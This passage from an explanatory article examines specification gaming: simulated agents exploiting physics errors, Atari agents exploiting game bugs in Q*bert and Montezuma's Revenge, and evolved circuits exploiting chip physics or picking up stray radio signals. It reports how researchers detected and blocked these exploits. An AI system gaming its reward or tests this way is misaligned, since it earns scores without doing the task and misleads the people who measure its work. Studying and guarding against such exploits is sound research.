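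A more accurate simulator would have stopped the twitching swimmers, but it would only have computed these falls more precisely. Rerunning a behaviour with half the time step therefore helps tell the two cases apart. For a weight on a spring, halving the step roughly halves the surplus energy gained per second, while a falling pole reaches the ground as before. The test would miss some errors, such as Feldt's overflow, because the force is too large for the space that stores it at any time step.

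### From the simulator to a real robot

Sim-to-real transfer means running a policy on hardware after training it in simulation. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) divides the differences between the two settings into a perception gap, in what the robot senses, and an action-dynamics gap, in how its actions move things. Free energy is part of the action-dynamics gap. Exploits that rely on it cannot transfer, because real limbs do not move in discrete time steps and so cannot gain energy from them. The tall creatures' trick should transfer well, because a tall robot would also fall over on a real floor.

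*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (Maloney, Ramchandani et al., 2026) describes a case similar to Sims's swimmers, a soft robotic fish with a motor-driven tail, trained in a simplified model of water. The model computes force from the tail's current speed and does not track the wake. For a stroke of size A and frequency f, the tail's speed is 2πAf, and thrust grows with the square of that speed. A 40-degree stroke once a second therefore produces the same thrust as a 4-degree flutter ten times a second. When the policy controlled the motor directly, it learned to flutter.

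Two obvious repairs failed. When the motor's speed was limited, the policy made smaller strokes at a higher frequency, and smoothing the commands also raised the frequency. Randomly varying the water's properties during training, a common way to make policies robust, would not help either, because thrust would still depend on speed alone. Nor would a shorter time step, because the error is in the equation. Maloney and colleagues instead had the policy set the size and rhythm of a smooth stroke with a capped frequency. They had fitted the water model to measurements between 1 and 4 beats per second. In simulation, the cap kept 97 per cent of the tail's motion, measured by velocity power, below 4 beats per second, compared with 44 per cent under direct control.

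The capped policy worked on the real fish, bringing it within 5 centimetres of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed runs in an outdoor pool, and within 20 centimetres in 13. Nobody tested the flutter policy on the fish. Maloney and colleagues have good reason to expect it to fail, because real fins get their thrust from a wake that the model leaves out, and the real motor was much weaker and slower than the simulated one. They say that only a test of both policies on hardware would settle the question.

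Evidence from robot arms is more direct, though not very precise. *ConCent* (2026) reports that policies trained in simulation often exploit unrealistic kinds of contact and then fail on the real robot. To prevent this, it fits the simulated contacts to one real demonstration and keeps the policy close to them. On tasks such as inserting a part, policies trained without this constraint did not transfer reliably. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), a study of robots that fit rods, gears and nuts, found that, across its tasks, policies with a clean grasp and a direct insertion transferred better than ones that exploited the simulator's contacts. This is a general observation without counts for each kind of policy, and it does not establish whether the exploiting policies failed completely.

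A failed transfer doesn't prove that there was an exploit. In *PGDG* (2026), a two-armed robot handled cardboard boxes, and the most common failure on hardware was the box slipping. The simulator treated the cardboard as rigid, but real cardboard gives way at the surface and its edges round off. The policy had done nothing odd in simulation, but it relied on grip that the real box didn't provide. Inaccurate physics doesn't always ruin a policy, either. For example, the fish's simulator had no wake and the wrong motor, but the capped strokes stayed within the range where the model had been checked.

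That range is harder to see when the simulator is a neural network trained on recordings. Dharna and colleagues recall that in 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy inside a learned imitation of the video game *Doom*. The policy learned to move in ways that kept the imitation's monsters from shooting fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such a policy will fail in the actual game, usually because it visits situations where the imitation is wrong.

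*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) measured the same problem on a model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Its rebuilt simulators predicted new recordings accurately. Policies trained in some of them fell in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 simulated episodes, but fell in all 80 episodes when tested under physics instead of the learned model. The failed policies had moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of a reference policy. The training data contained 10,000 rows of walking and no falls, so the network meant to predict falls had no examples of them.

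## Faults in Atari games and their emulators

When an agent scores by exploiting a fault in an emulated Atari game, the fault may be in the original game, which the emulator has copied correctly, or in the emulator itself. Playing the same moves on an original console can show which it is, and someone has done this for the best-known case.

### Two faults in *Q\*bert*

In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. Landing on a platform changes its colour, and the level ends when all of them have changed. Enemies, including a purple spring, chase the player. Jumping off the pyramid is supposed to cost a life.

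Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained players for this and seven other Atari games with the evolution strategy described earlier. Each episode lasted until the player lost all its lives or reached the cap of 25,000 decisions. At four frames per decision and 60 frames a second, the cap allows about 28 minutes of play.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also gave the search the game's points unaltered. Some reinforcement learning set-ups clip rewards, so that a very large reward counts no more than a modest one. They think that not clipping drew their players towards whatever scored most, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. In *Alien*, for example, the player picked up an item that made it invincible, went to the spot where enemies appear, and collected points for each new arrival. The rules of *Alien* allow this, but in *Q\*bert* the search found two behaviours that depend on faults.

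In one exploit, the player waits until an enemy is beside it and then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, and the player scores points for the kill. The game doesn't count the player's fall as a lost life, so the player can repeat the trick indefinitely, and never completes the first level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues learned that this was a known bug, but they don't explain its cause.

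In their February 2018 preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain the same loop differently. They write that the player does lose a life, but that the points for the enemy are enough to win an extra one. In the published account, the player loses no life in the fall. Neither account gives a score at which the game awards a life, so it remains unsettled whether points earn lives in the Atari version of *Q\*bert*. The published explanation is probably more reliable, since it came later and was written with the knowledge that other people had met the bug.

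The paper became famous for a new behaviour. The player completes the first level with a particular sequence of moves, then hops from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game should then move on to the second level, but instead the platforms blink and the score climbs to nearly a million before the cap ends the episode, an average of about 600 points per second of play. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain this fault either.

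### The run that scored 263,242

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three separate players on *Q\*bert* and tested each one in 30 games.

| Training run | Mean score over 30 games | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 263,242 | 433,050 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 6 |
| Lowest | 5,137 | 4,094 |

The highest run has a mean score of 263,242 and a standard deviation well above that. *Q\*bert* does not give negative scores, so the scores cannot be spread evenly around the mean. A few enormous scores and many small ones would produce these figures. According to the preprint, the network that found the blinking platforms could not always trigger them, and 22 of its 30 test games ended with a low score.

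Neither version of the paper states that those 30 games are the ones behind the mean of 263,242. That is an inference, but the arithmetic supports it. Suppose that 8 games end with a high score H and the other 22 with a low score L. Then

(8H + 22L) / 30 = 263,242

(H − L) · √(8/30 · 22/30) = 433,050

and the solution is H ≈ 981,000 and L ≈ 2,100. The high score is close to a million, as the preprint reports, and the low one is what a poor player might get. If the standard deviation divides by 29 instead of 30, the two scores become about 969,000 and 6,500. With seven successes instead of eight, H would have to exceed a million, and with nine, L would be negative. Of course, real games would not all end on exactly two scores, but eight fits best.

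A public copy of the code, *meta_pop*, comes with a note giving the same count, 8 of 30 runs, and advice to rerun the player until the bug appears. The count may well have been carried over from the original with the code, so it is better evidence for how to read the table than for the rate.

The network always chose the action with the highest output, and the test varied only the random number of idle steps, up to 30, before play began. Whether the exploit worked therefore evidently depended on timing that the network had not learned to control. The exploit was also rarely found. The other two players show no sign of it, and neither do three more that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained with their own version of the rival evolution strategy by Salimans and colleagues. The best of those three scored 12,775.

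The evolution strategy only ranks its variants, so one that scores a million points has no more influence on the search than one that comes first by ten points.

### Where the *Q\*bert* faults lie

The search ran on an emulator, but the blinking platforms also appear on an original console, so they are not an emulator error. Chrabaszcz and colleagues link to a video of this in the published version of their paper. They mention no such test for the repeated fall with an enemy, but they describe it as a bug in the game, which is probably right because it was already known.

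### The reappearing key in *Montezuma's Revenge*

Other Atari cases are harder to classify. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player moves through a series of rooms, collects keys and jewels, and avoids traps and enemies. Points are so rare that random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, avoided this problem by using one recording of human play that scored 71,500 points. They started the agent near the end of the recording and let it practise until at least a fifth of its attempts matched the recorded score from there. Then they moved the starting point back a little and repeated the process until the agent was playing from the beginning. The trained agent scored 74,500, mainly because it picked up more diamonds. It also used a key that had reappeared after enough time had passed,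 which let it take a route that was not in the recording.

The key's reappearance has two conflicting explanations. *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*, the notes OpenAI published with the code, says the agent "learns to exploit a flaw in the emulator" to make the key reappear. In the paper, Salimans and Chen attribute it to "a feature of the game that was unknown to us". Neither text reports a test on a console.

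The key's return is much more likely to be a rule that the researchers had not met before than a flaw in the emulator. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) points out that some levels require the key from the first room more than once, so a player sometimes has to wait for it to return. Nobody could finish the game if the key did not reappear, so it must do so by design.

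The rule still allows some odd play. Mhammedi and Cohan trained their own agents on the game, and some of the best ones go back and forth between the first room and the room next to it until the key reappears, instead of fetching keys from distant rooms. This sometimes lets them finish a level faster. Mhammedi and Cohan attribute their highest results to this behavior. The best of these averaged 263,111 points, compared with 196,312 across all ten training runs.

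### The treasure room and the middle room

Each level of *Montezuma's Revenge* ends in a treasure room, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing until the game moves the player on. A certain sequence of actions prevents that move, so the player can stay and collect gems indefinitely. *Go-Explore* (2019), by Ecoffet and colleagues, describes this as a little-known bug called the "treasure room curse" and gives unusually good figures for how often a search found it.

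Go-Explore is a method for games with rare rewards. It groups similar screens into cells and archives the highest-scoring route to each cell, or the shortest if scores tie. The search repeatedly picks a cell, restores the game to that point, and takes random actions for 100 steps. This phase uses no neural network. A second phase trains a network on the best routes, using the method of Salimans and Chen.

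Ecoffet and colleagues ran the first phase 100 times, and 57 of the runs completed the first level. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring route used the treasure room bug, so a search that reached the treasure room nearly always exploited it. Accounts like that of the boat race don't include such counts, so readers can't tell from them whether an exploit is rare or typical.

The archive's rules probably helped the search exploit the bug. When a new route to a cell collects one more gem than the stored route, the archive replaces the stored route and resets its count of how often the search has picked that cell. The reset makes the search more likely to pick the cell again, and random actions from the treasure room then sometimes collect another gem. The search can repeat this cycle without modeling the game or recognizing the bug. Before the second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues removed the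 routes that used the bug, so their trained networks learned from ordinary play.

Mhammedi and Cohan guard against the same bug when they test finished agents by discarding any game in which the agent collects 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points. During their own search, they also found an undocumented fault in the middle room of each level, where a skull rolls along a platform. If the player jumps left from a rope and touches the platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. The key in the first room is designed to come back after a while, so the player can fetch it and repeat the jump for unlimited points.

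To block this, Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a small detector. Whenever the player earned points, it compared part of the screen with stored images of the middle room and checked the last four frames for a sudden movement near the rope. If both checks were positive, the search treated the player as dead and continued from another saved position. They left the game itself unchanged, which is necessary for scores to be comparable with other people's.

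The line between ordinary play and exploiting a bug is unclear in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Waiting for a key, staying in the treasure room and jumping from the rope all earn points through repetition. Mhammedi and Cohan count only the scores from waiting for the key, because they consider its reappearance a feature. The effects on play support this distinction, since waiting for the key helps a player finish levels sooner, while the two bugs keep the player on one level. No console test is on record for either bug. Both papers treat them as faults in the game itself, which is plausible but less certain than for the blinking platforms in *Q\*bert*.

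### Faults in the emulation software

Researchers usually run Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a software library that contains an emulator and passes the screen and the points to the agent. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on Go-Explore by Ecoffet, Huizinga, Clune and colleagues, mentions two faults in ALE itself that affected *Montezuma's Revenge*.

One fault prevented the score from exceeding a million points. The human record is 1.2 million, so the researchers patched the fault to make the comparison fair. A search for high scores would not favour behaviour that triggers this fault. It made good performance look worse, like the physics engine fault that threw correctly placed cans out of a basket.

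To work around the other fault, the researchers ended the episode as soon as the player died, but only in *Montezuma's Revenge* and only in one version of their method. This suggests that the fault arose in play after a lost life. Such a fault could in principle help or harm the player.

### Memorized moves and sticky actions

The routes in Go-Explore's archive are lists of button presses. The games are deterministic, so replaying a list from the same start, with each press on the same frame, always leads to the same result. An agent can therefore score well by memorizing what to press and when, without reacting to the screen.

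Salimans and Chen describe the game itself as deterministic, so its repeatability does not seem to be a defect of the emulator. An original cartridge should also repeat itself if it received identical presses on identical frames, but no person can press buttons that precisely for a quarter of an hour. The emulator makes this possible, and it also lets researchers save a game at any point and restart from there. The programmers of the 1980s could rely on imprecise human players to make each game different. An agent in an emulator can repeat its presses exactly, so it can benefit from the determinism without any program malfunctioning.

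Irpan (2018) raised two objections in a blog post on the first announcement of Go-Explore. The first was that the test did not disturb the agent enough, which he thought would be easy to fix by retraining and testing the agent with more noise. He cared more about the second, that the search needs either a fully deterministic game or the ability to restart from arbitrary points during training. Ecoffet and colleagues replied in their 2019 paper that many robots will learn in simulators, which researchers can make deterministic and restart at will, and that the reliability of the finished policy is what matters there. They accepted that other problems do not allow this and need a separate benchmark.

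The older method of disturbing an agent forced it to do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start of the game. Hazards run on a timer, so even a short delay changes where they are, and a fixed sequence of inputs no longer works. After the delay, though, the game is as predictable as before.

Machado and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, called sticky actions. On every frame, the game has a fixed chance, usually 25 per cent, of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. A new press arrives on time in 75 per cent of cases, one frame late in about 19 per cent, and later than that in about 6 per cent. Since a frame lasts a sixtieth of a second, most of these delays are no worse than a person's own imprecision. But if a memorized list needs ten presses on exactly the right frames, all ten arrive on time in only about 6 per cent of attempts (0.75<sup>10</sup>).

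Salimans and Chen tried several disturbances on their agent for *Montezuma's Revenge*:

| Disturbance | Score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the agent's own slight randomness | 74,500 |
| Up to 30 idle steps at the start | at least 71,500 in most games |
| Sticky actions, 25 per cent per frame | 10,000 on average |
| A random action 1 per cent of the time, held for four steps | 8,400 on average |

The result with idle steps shows that the agent was responding to the screen and not merely replaying a memorized list of presses, which a delayed start would have ruined. But it had practised along a single recorded route, and small disturbances during play cut its score by more than 85 per cent. Salimans and Chen add that human players also score considerably lower under such conditions, though the drop is smaller. They describe that comparison as anecdotal.

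Sticky actions have since become the recommended test for Atari agents. The 2019 version of Go-Explore used them, together with idle starts, in its second phase and in all its final tests. Its networks averaged 43,763 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* and completed the first level 99.8 per cent of the time. *First return, then explore* addressed the objection about training with a version in which a trained policy plays its way back to a promising cell instead of restoring a saved game. With some built-in knowledge of the game, such as the player's position and keys, this version averaged 97,728 points.

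This kind of noise removes exploits that need exact timing. The blinking platforms in *Q\*bert* might be one of them, since a different start was already enough to prevent them in most games, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested only with idle steps, so their results don't show whether this noise would prevent them too. The noise offers less protection against faults that tolerate some delay. Mhammedi and Cohan used sticky actions throughout their Atari experiments, and their search still found the middle room bug. That search could return to a saved position and try again whenever the noise spoiled a jump, so the find does not prove that a finished agent could repeat the trick reliably. Their finished agents did learn to wait for the key under the same noise, as expected, since waiting hardly depends on the exact frame.

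## Evolved circuits that used unintended electrical effects

Adrian Thompson ran an evolutionary search at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s that scored each candidate circuit by measuring the output of a real chip, so there was no simulator or emulator to exploit. Thompson (1997) explains in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that he wanted the search to use the real behaviour of silicon, including behaviour that a designer's simplified model would leave out.

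### A digital chip with analogue parts

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose physical circuit the user can change within moments by writing to its memory. It contains many small cells, each able to perform a simple logical operation such as AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The bits in the memory set each cell's operation and its connections to neighbouring cells.

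Thompson used a pre-release version of the Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with 64 rows of 64 cells. Its internal connections carry signals in only one direction, so no set of bits can join two outputs and damage the chip. He could therefore load random bits without checking them.

Each cell is a group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that its output usually ends up at either 0 or 5 volts. Digital designers treat the output as always 0 or 1, but while it is changing, it passes through all the voltages in between. The time this takes depends on the temperature and differs slightly from cell to cell.

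Designers follow rules that make these details irrelevant. Usually a clock, a regular pulse sent to the whole chip, controls when a signal may travel around a loop back to the cell it came from. The pulses are far enough apart for every cell to settle before the next one.

Without a clock, logic alone may not determine what a loop does. Suppose a cell outputs the opposite of its input, and a wire carries the output straight back to the input. According to logic, the output must be 0 if it is 1, and 1 if it is 0. A real cell either settles at a voltage between those for 0 and 1 or oscillates at a speed that depends on its delay. Predicting which requires detailed knowledge of the transistors, so digital designers normally avoid such loops.

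### Thompson's tone discriminator

Thompson wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, because the circuit can count the ticks in each cycle of the wave. Thompson provided no clock, and no external resistors or capacitors that could have measured time instead.

The search could use only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's cells. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Even a signal that circulated through all 100 cells in a ring, reversing on each lap, would repeat about every microsecond, a hundredth of a cycle of the faster tone. Thompson recalls that many people thought the task was impossible.

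A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, described each candidate circuit. There are about 10<sup>542</sup> such strings. The search started with 50 random strings and produced each new generation as follows.

1. Load each of the 50 strings onto the chip and play ten half-second tones into the circuit, five of each frequency in random order. This takes five seconds per circuit.
2. Copy the highest-scoring string into the next generation unchanged.
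3. Produce the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, so that the best string has on average twice as many offspring as the middle one. In 70 per cent of cases, join part of one parent's string to part of another's.
4. Flip a few random bits, on average 2.7 per string.

To score a circuit, Thompson used an integrator, a device that adds up the output voltage over the length of a tone. If i<sub>t</sub> is the integrator's reading at the end of tone t, the fitness is proportional to

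| k<sub>1</sub> · (sum of i<sub>t</sub> over the 1 kHz tones) − k<sub>2</sub> · (sum of i<sub>t</sub> over the 10 kHz tones) |

with k<sub>1</sub> = 1/30,730.746 and k<sub>2</sub> = 1/30,527.973. The score is therefore high when the average output voltage differs greatly between the two tones. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so it doesn't matter which tone produces the high output.

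Thompson set the two constants by measurement to block an exploit, so that a circuit that copies its input to its output would score zero. Such a circuit is useless because its output is high half the time for either tone. But the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two square waves, about 0.7 per cent apart, judging by the constants. When both constants were 1, copying therefore earned a small score, and the search got stuck because no small change to a copying circuit led to anything better.

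He also had to replace a coarser score, which checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a 1 from a 0. The search had failed with that score in earlier experiments, and the first generation of the successful run suggests why. Its best circuit produced a constant 5 volts for either tone and scored slightly above zero only because of measurement noise. To improve on such a circuit, a search needs a score that rewards even a slight difference in output between the two tones. If the output is high 52 per cent of the time for one tone and 50 per cent for the other, the integrator can register the difference, but a pass-or-fail check may well give the circuit no credit.

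The best circuit changed as follows over the run:

| Generation | Output for the 1 kHz tone | Output for the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | High, with occasional drops | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high | Mostly low |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 4,100 | Steadily low | Steadily high |

At generation 650, the circuit had solved about half the problem. Its output averaged nearly 5 volts for one tone and about 2.5 volts for the other, roughly half the greatest possible difference. The circuit from generation 2,550 produced waveforms that Thompson says would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 2,800, the high and low outputs had swapped places, which the score allowed.

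Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000, although he saw no further change after about 4,100. The run required about 250,000 tests of five seconds each, or two weeks of testing, which agrees with his figure of two to three weeks for the whole experiment. He notes that the search took no human time, since he was working on another project while it ran.

### Cells with no path to the output

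Thompson then tried to find out which cells the final circuit needed. He first traced every chain of connections that could lead to the output, including connections that logically should have had no effect. About half the cells and wires were not part of any such chain.

Next, he wrote a program that picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and measured the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell; otherwise, it left the clamp in place and tried another. Some cells had so little effect on their own that the program clamped them without detecting a loss, and the loss became obvious only once it had added up. For these cells, Thompson watched the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for stray spikes.

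In the end, 32 cells could not be clamped without making the circuit worse. Some of them had no connected path to the output. Clamping one of these in the top left corner produced unwanted pulses or a small delay when the tone changed. Clamping one in the bottom right corner made the circuit much worse, even though its output went to none of its neighbours. However, two active connections passed through that cell on their way elsewhere, so it was not completely separate from the rest.

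Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells might affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one conductor induces a voltage in another. He did not test either explanation in the paper.

He and Paul Layzell later worked out much of how the circuit operates. When the input goes high, nearly all the loops in the circuit stop working as loops. The cells settle at fixed values within 20 nanoseconds, and one remaining loop holds the output steady. The output changes only after the input falls again, and it reaches the correct level within 200 nanoseconds.

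The circuit's timing is hard to explain because its output depends on how long the high half of each cycle lasts, 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one, yet the circuit appears to be inactive throughout that half. Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the high half. They also routed internal signals to an external pin, one at a time, and built a detector on the chip for very brief pulses, but found no activity. Neither a digital simulation of the circuit nor a copy made from separate chips could tell the tones apart.

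One clue came from an ancestor of the circuit, the first in the run to respond to frequency at all. After each pulse it oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Its immediate predecessor had an identical logic diagram but always oscillated at the slower speed. The mutations between them had changed only details that would make no difference in a circuit that followed the digital rules, such as the source of an input that a cell's operation did not use.

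Thompson and Layzell guessed that some unintended capacitance on the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse and changes how the loops start oscillating afterwards. They ruled out several other explanations, including heat generated by the circuit itself. Bird and Layzell's 2002 paper, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, still described capacitance only as a possibility.

The unconnected cells seem to influence the circuit by fine-tuning signal delays. All of them are next to, or on, the paths of signals whose delays are crucial. When Thompson and Layzell varied those delays in a simulation of part of the circuit, the result resembled the effect of interfering with the cells. This evidence doesn't settle whether the cells act through the power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

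### One temperature and one place on the chip

The circuit's behavior changed more gradually with temperature than short accounts suggest. During the search, the chip's case was at 31 ± 5 °C. At that temperature, the final circuit's output was steadily high for inputs above 4.5 kHz and steadily low for inputs below 1.6 kHz, with a wide margin around both test tones.

Thompson heated the chip to 43 degrees with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 degrees by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Heat shifted the circuit's whole response towards higher frequencies. At 43 degrees, the output for the 10 kHz tone was 0 volts for a small fraction of the time, so the frequency needed for a steady high output must have more than doubled. At 23.5 degrees, the output for the 1 kHz tone was occasionally high. Without a clock, the circuit could measure time only by the electrical behaviour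 of its components, which changes with temperature.

Thompson moved the final population to a different 10-by-10 region of the same chip to test whether the circuit also depended on particular cells. The best circuit from the old region scored about 7 per cent less in the new one, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, which took about seven hours of testing, the search recovered perfect performance. When Thompson moved the new population back to the original region, the leading circuit again lost some of its score, but another member worked perfectly.

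He had not yet tried a second chip. When he and Layzell later loaded the circuit onto another chip of the same model, it performed worse.

The score did not penalize this dependence, because every candidate ran in the same corner of the same chip. Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, kept at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on how well it worked on all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. He expected this to help but did not promise success, since no test can include every combination of conditions.

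The search used the chip in a way its manufacturer had not intended. This exploit is unusual because Thompson had set up the experiment to allow such use and the circuit performed the task he gave it.

### The evolved radio

Layzell's own experiments produced circuits that earned high scores without doing their task. He built the evolvable motherboard, a board with programmable switches that could connect plug-in components in any combination. Using ten transistors, he tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal.

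Oscillators usually get their timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Slow ones need large capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted the search to manage without them. Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, however, and preliminary searches that rewarded only oscillation got nowhere. He therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. Bird and Layzell give the fitness as

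a + k · (f<sub>min</sub> / f<sub>max</sub>) · (f<sub>target</sub> − |f<sub>target</sub> − f|)

where a is the average amplitude of the output, f its average frequency, and k a constant. The lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings are f<sub>min</sub> and f<sub>max</sub>, so their ratio is 1 for a perfectly steady signal and lower for an unsteady one. The last bracket is greatest when the frequency is exactly on target. If the frequency was 60 Hz or lower, the circuit scored only a.

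Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, with a frequency within 1 per cent of the target and an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequency.

Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their outputs were weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and that their frequencies fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Tracks on the printed circuit board acted as an aerial and led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so even a faint signal could affect the circuit.

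The scoring equipment took its 20 readings over 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at 25 kHz, so a borrowed signal only had to stay stable for that long. It also had to exceed 10 millivolts for the equipment to register its frequency, and the weakest of these outputs were at that limit.

Layzell had guarded against other false signals. He chose the 60 Hz limit so that a circuit could not earn points for the frequency of mains hum, which is 50 Hz in Britain. His method of measuring frequency also prevented aliasing, an error that occurs when readings are too far apart. For example, if equipment checks a signal 200 times a second, a 100 Hz signal can produce alternating high and low readings, and so can a 300 Hz signal, because it completes one and a half cycles between readings.

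*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reports the same exploit in oscillators evolved on an FPGA. They met their target by aliasing, with an output at a multiple of the intended frequency. Their frequencies also varied with temperature and from chip to chip.

The evidence for the radio explanation is good but indirect. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when a person's hand came near and fell if the person was earthed. This confirms that the circuits could pick up faint electrical influences, but it doesn't show that the computers were the source. Bird and Layzell write that "it seems" some circuits had amplified radio signals. They do not report switching off the computers to see whether the output stopped, and they do not say how many circuits behaved this way.

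They had better evidence that some circuits depended on the oscilloscope used to observe them. In some of Layzell's earlier experiments, a circuit stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope, which had connected it to 0 volts through a resistance of 10 million ohms. The circuit worked in a simulation that replaced the oscilloscope with a resistor.

Some of the real oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading the circuit restored the oscillation whether or not the iron was on, but the oscillators failed if the computer set the switches in a different order during loading. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuit needed some initial condition, such as an electric charge left by the original order, and that the iron had slightly disturbed the power supply.

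The radio therefore differs from Thompson's circuit in whether it did its task, not in how much it depended on its surroundings. Thompson's circuit produced an output that followed the tone at its input, and it gave sensible results for frequencies the search had never tested, so anyone in that laboratory could have used it to tell the two tones apart. An oscillator that stops when someone unplugs a soldering iron is unreliable, but it does what Layzell asked for until then. The radio circuits, whether or not a borrowed signal counts as a resource, generated no steady 25 kHz signal of their own. They passed a two-millisecond check with a faint, unstable copy of interference.

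Bird and Layzell argue that an ordinary simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmer must decide in advance which influences can reach a circuit. A programmer simulating ten transistors would have had no reason to include radio emissions from the computer running the search. The radio therefore differs from exploits such as Sims's twitching swimmers, which depended on errors in a simulator.

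They knew of only one earlier device that had developed a new sense this way, which Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask put electrodes in a solution of ferrous sulphate, where threads of iron grew along the paths of greatest current. When the system behaved as he wanted, he rewarded it with more current, which let the threads grow further. In about half a day, he could train it to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

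### The revival on modern chips

Work like Thompson's largely stopped around 2000. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, blame the loss of the chip. Xilinx had published the format of the configuration bits for its XC6200 series, but it then discontinued the series, and manufacturers stopped documenting the formats of newer chips. Without that information, researchers cannot tell which bit controls which connection. Other researchers instead blame slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. Both problems were real. At five seconds per test, evolving a circuit on 100 cells had already taken two weeks.

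The work became possible again when the open-source Project IceStorm documented the configuration format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA. Whitley and colleagues used 96 of the chip's logic blocks and restricted the connections to keep the search manageable.

They first tested how much chips of the same model differ. They hand-designed an oscillator in which a signal passes through all 96 blocks in sequence, and loaded it onto four boards at room temperature.

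| Board, fastest first | Frequency of the same hand-made oscillator (MHz) |
|---|---|
| Board 2 | 9.912 |
| Board 3 | 9.538 |
| Board 1 | 9.503 |
| Board 4 | 9.365 |

The fastest board ran almost 6 per cent faster than the slowest. No search had shaped this circuit, so the differences come from the chips themselves. Any circuit that uses its own delays to keep time will show them, whether a person or a search designed it. Manufacturers also use such variation. *Circuit Shorts*, a 2021 article in the electronics magazine Elektor, describes physical unclonable functions, which use the accidental differences between chips to give each one its own identity.

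An evolved oscillator depended far more on its chip. Whitley and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier circuit of Thompson's that oscillated about once a millisecond. They counted how many times per second the output rose past a trigger voltage, and set the fitness to 1/|f − n|, where f is the target and n the count. A circuit that misses the target by 100 pulses scores 0.01, by 4 scores 0.25, and by 1 scores 1. This explains why their best score jumped from a quarter of the maximum to the maximum within five generations, even though the frequency may have improved by only a few pulses per second.

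The winning circuit was a poor oscillator. Its output stayed high and dropped briefly at irregular intervals, and the equipment counted a pulse each time it rose again. The score depended on the number of pulses in one second, not their spacing. In later measurements, the frequency was off by as much as 100 Hz. Whitley and colleagues suggest that the one-second test may have been too short. Short tests were also part of the problem with the radio circuits. They count the result as a reproduction of Thompson's oscillator, which is fair as a demonstration that the search works on modern chips but overstates how well the circuit works.

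When they loaded this circuit onto three other boards, it produced no measurable output on two of them. On the third, it ran at about 30 kHz, about thirty times too fast for a millisecond oscillator. Heating the original chip to 62 degrees raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to 0 volts. In a refrigerator at 7 degrees, the chip gave no output for several minutes, until it had warmed towards its normal operating temperature. Thompson's discriminator, by comparison, had kept working with only small errors outside its usual temperature range.

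The group has continued this work in Derek Whitley's doctoral dissertation, *The Intrinsic Evolution of Reconfigurable Electronic Circuitry* (2024), and in *BitstreamEvolution*, open-source software that lets others run similar experiments. Users can score a circuit by its pulse count, how much its voltage varies, or a combination of the two. None of these options directly rewards evenly spaced pulses.

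In 2021 Whitley and colleagues were also trying to re-evolve Thompson's tone discriminator, which takes much longer to evolve than an oscillator. Loading each candidate onto their chip took about 3.5 seconds, so loading alone would take ten days in a search as long as Thompson's. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported a tone discriminator evolved on an iCE40, using a method that could load new circuits more than 130 times as fast as earlier approaches.

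## What the cases share

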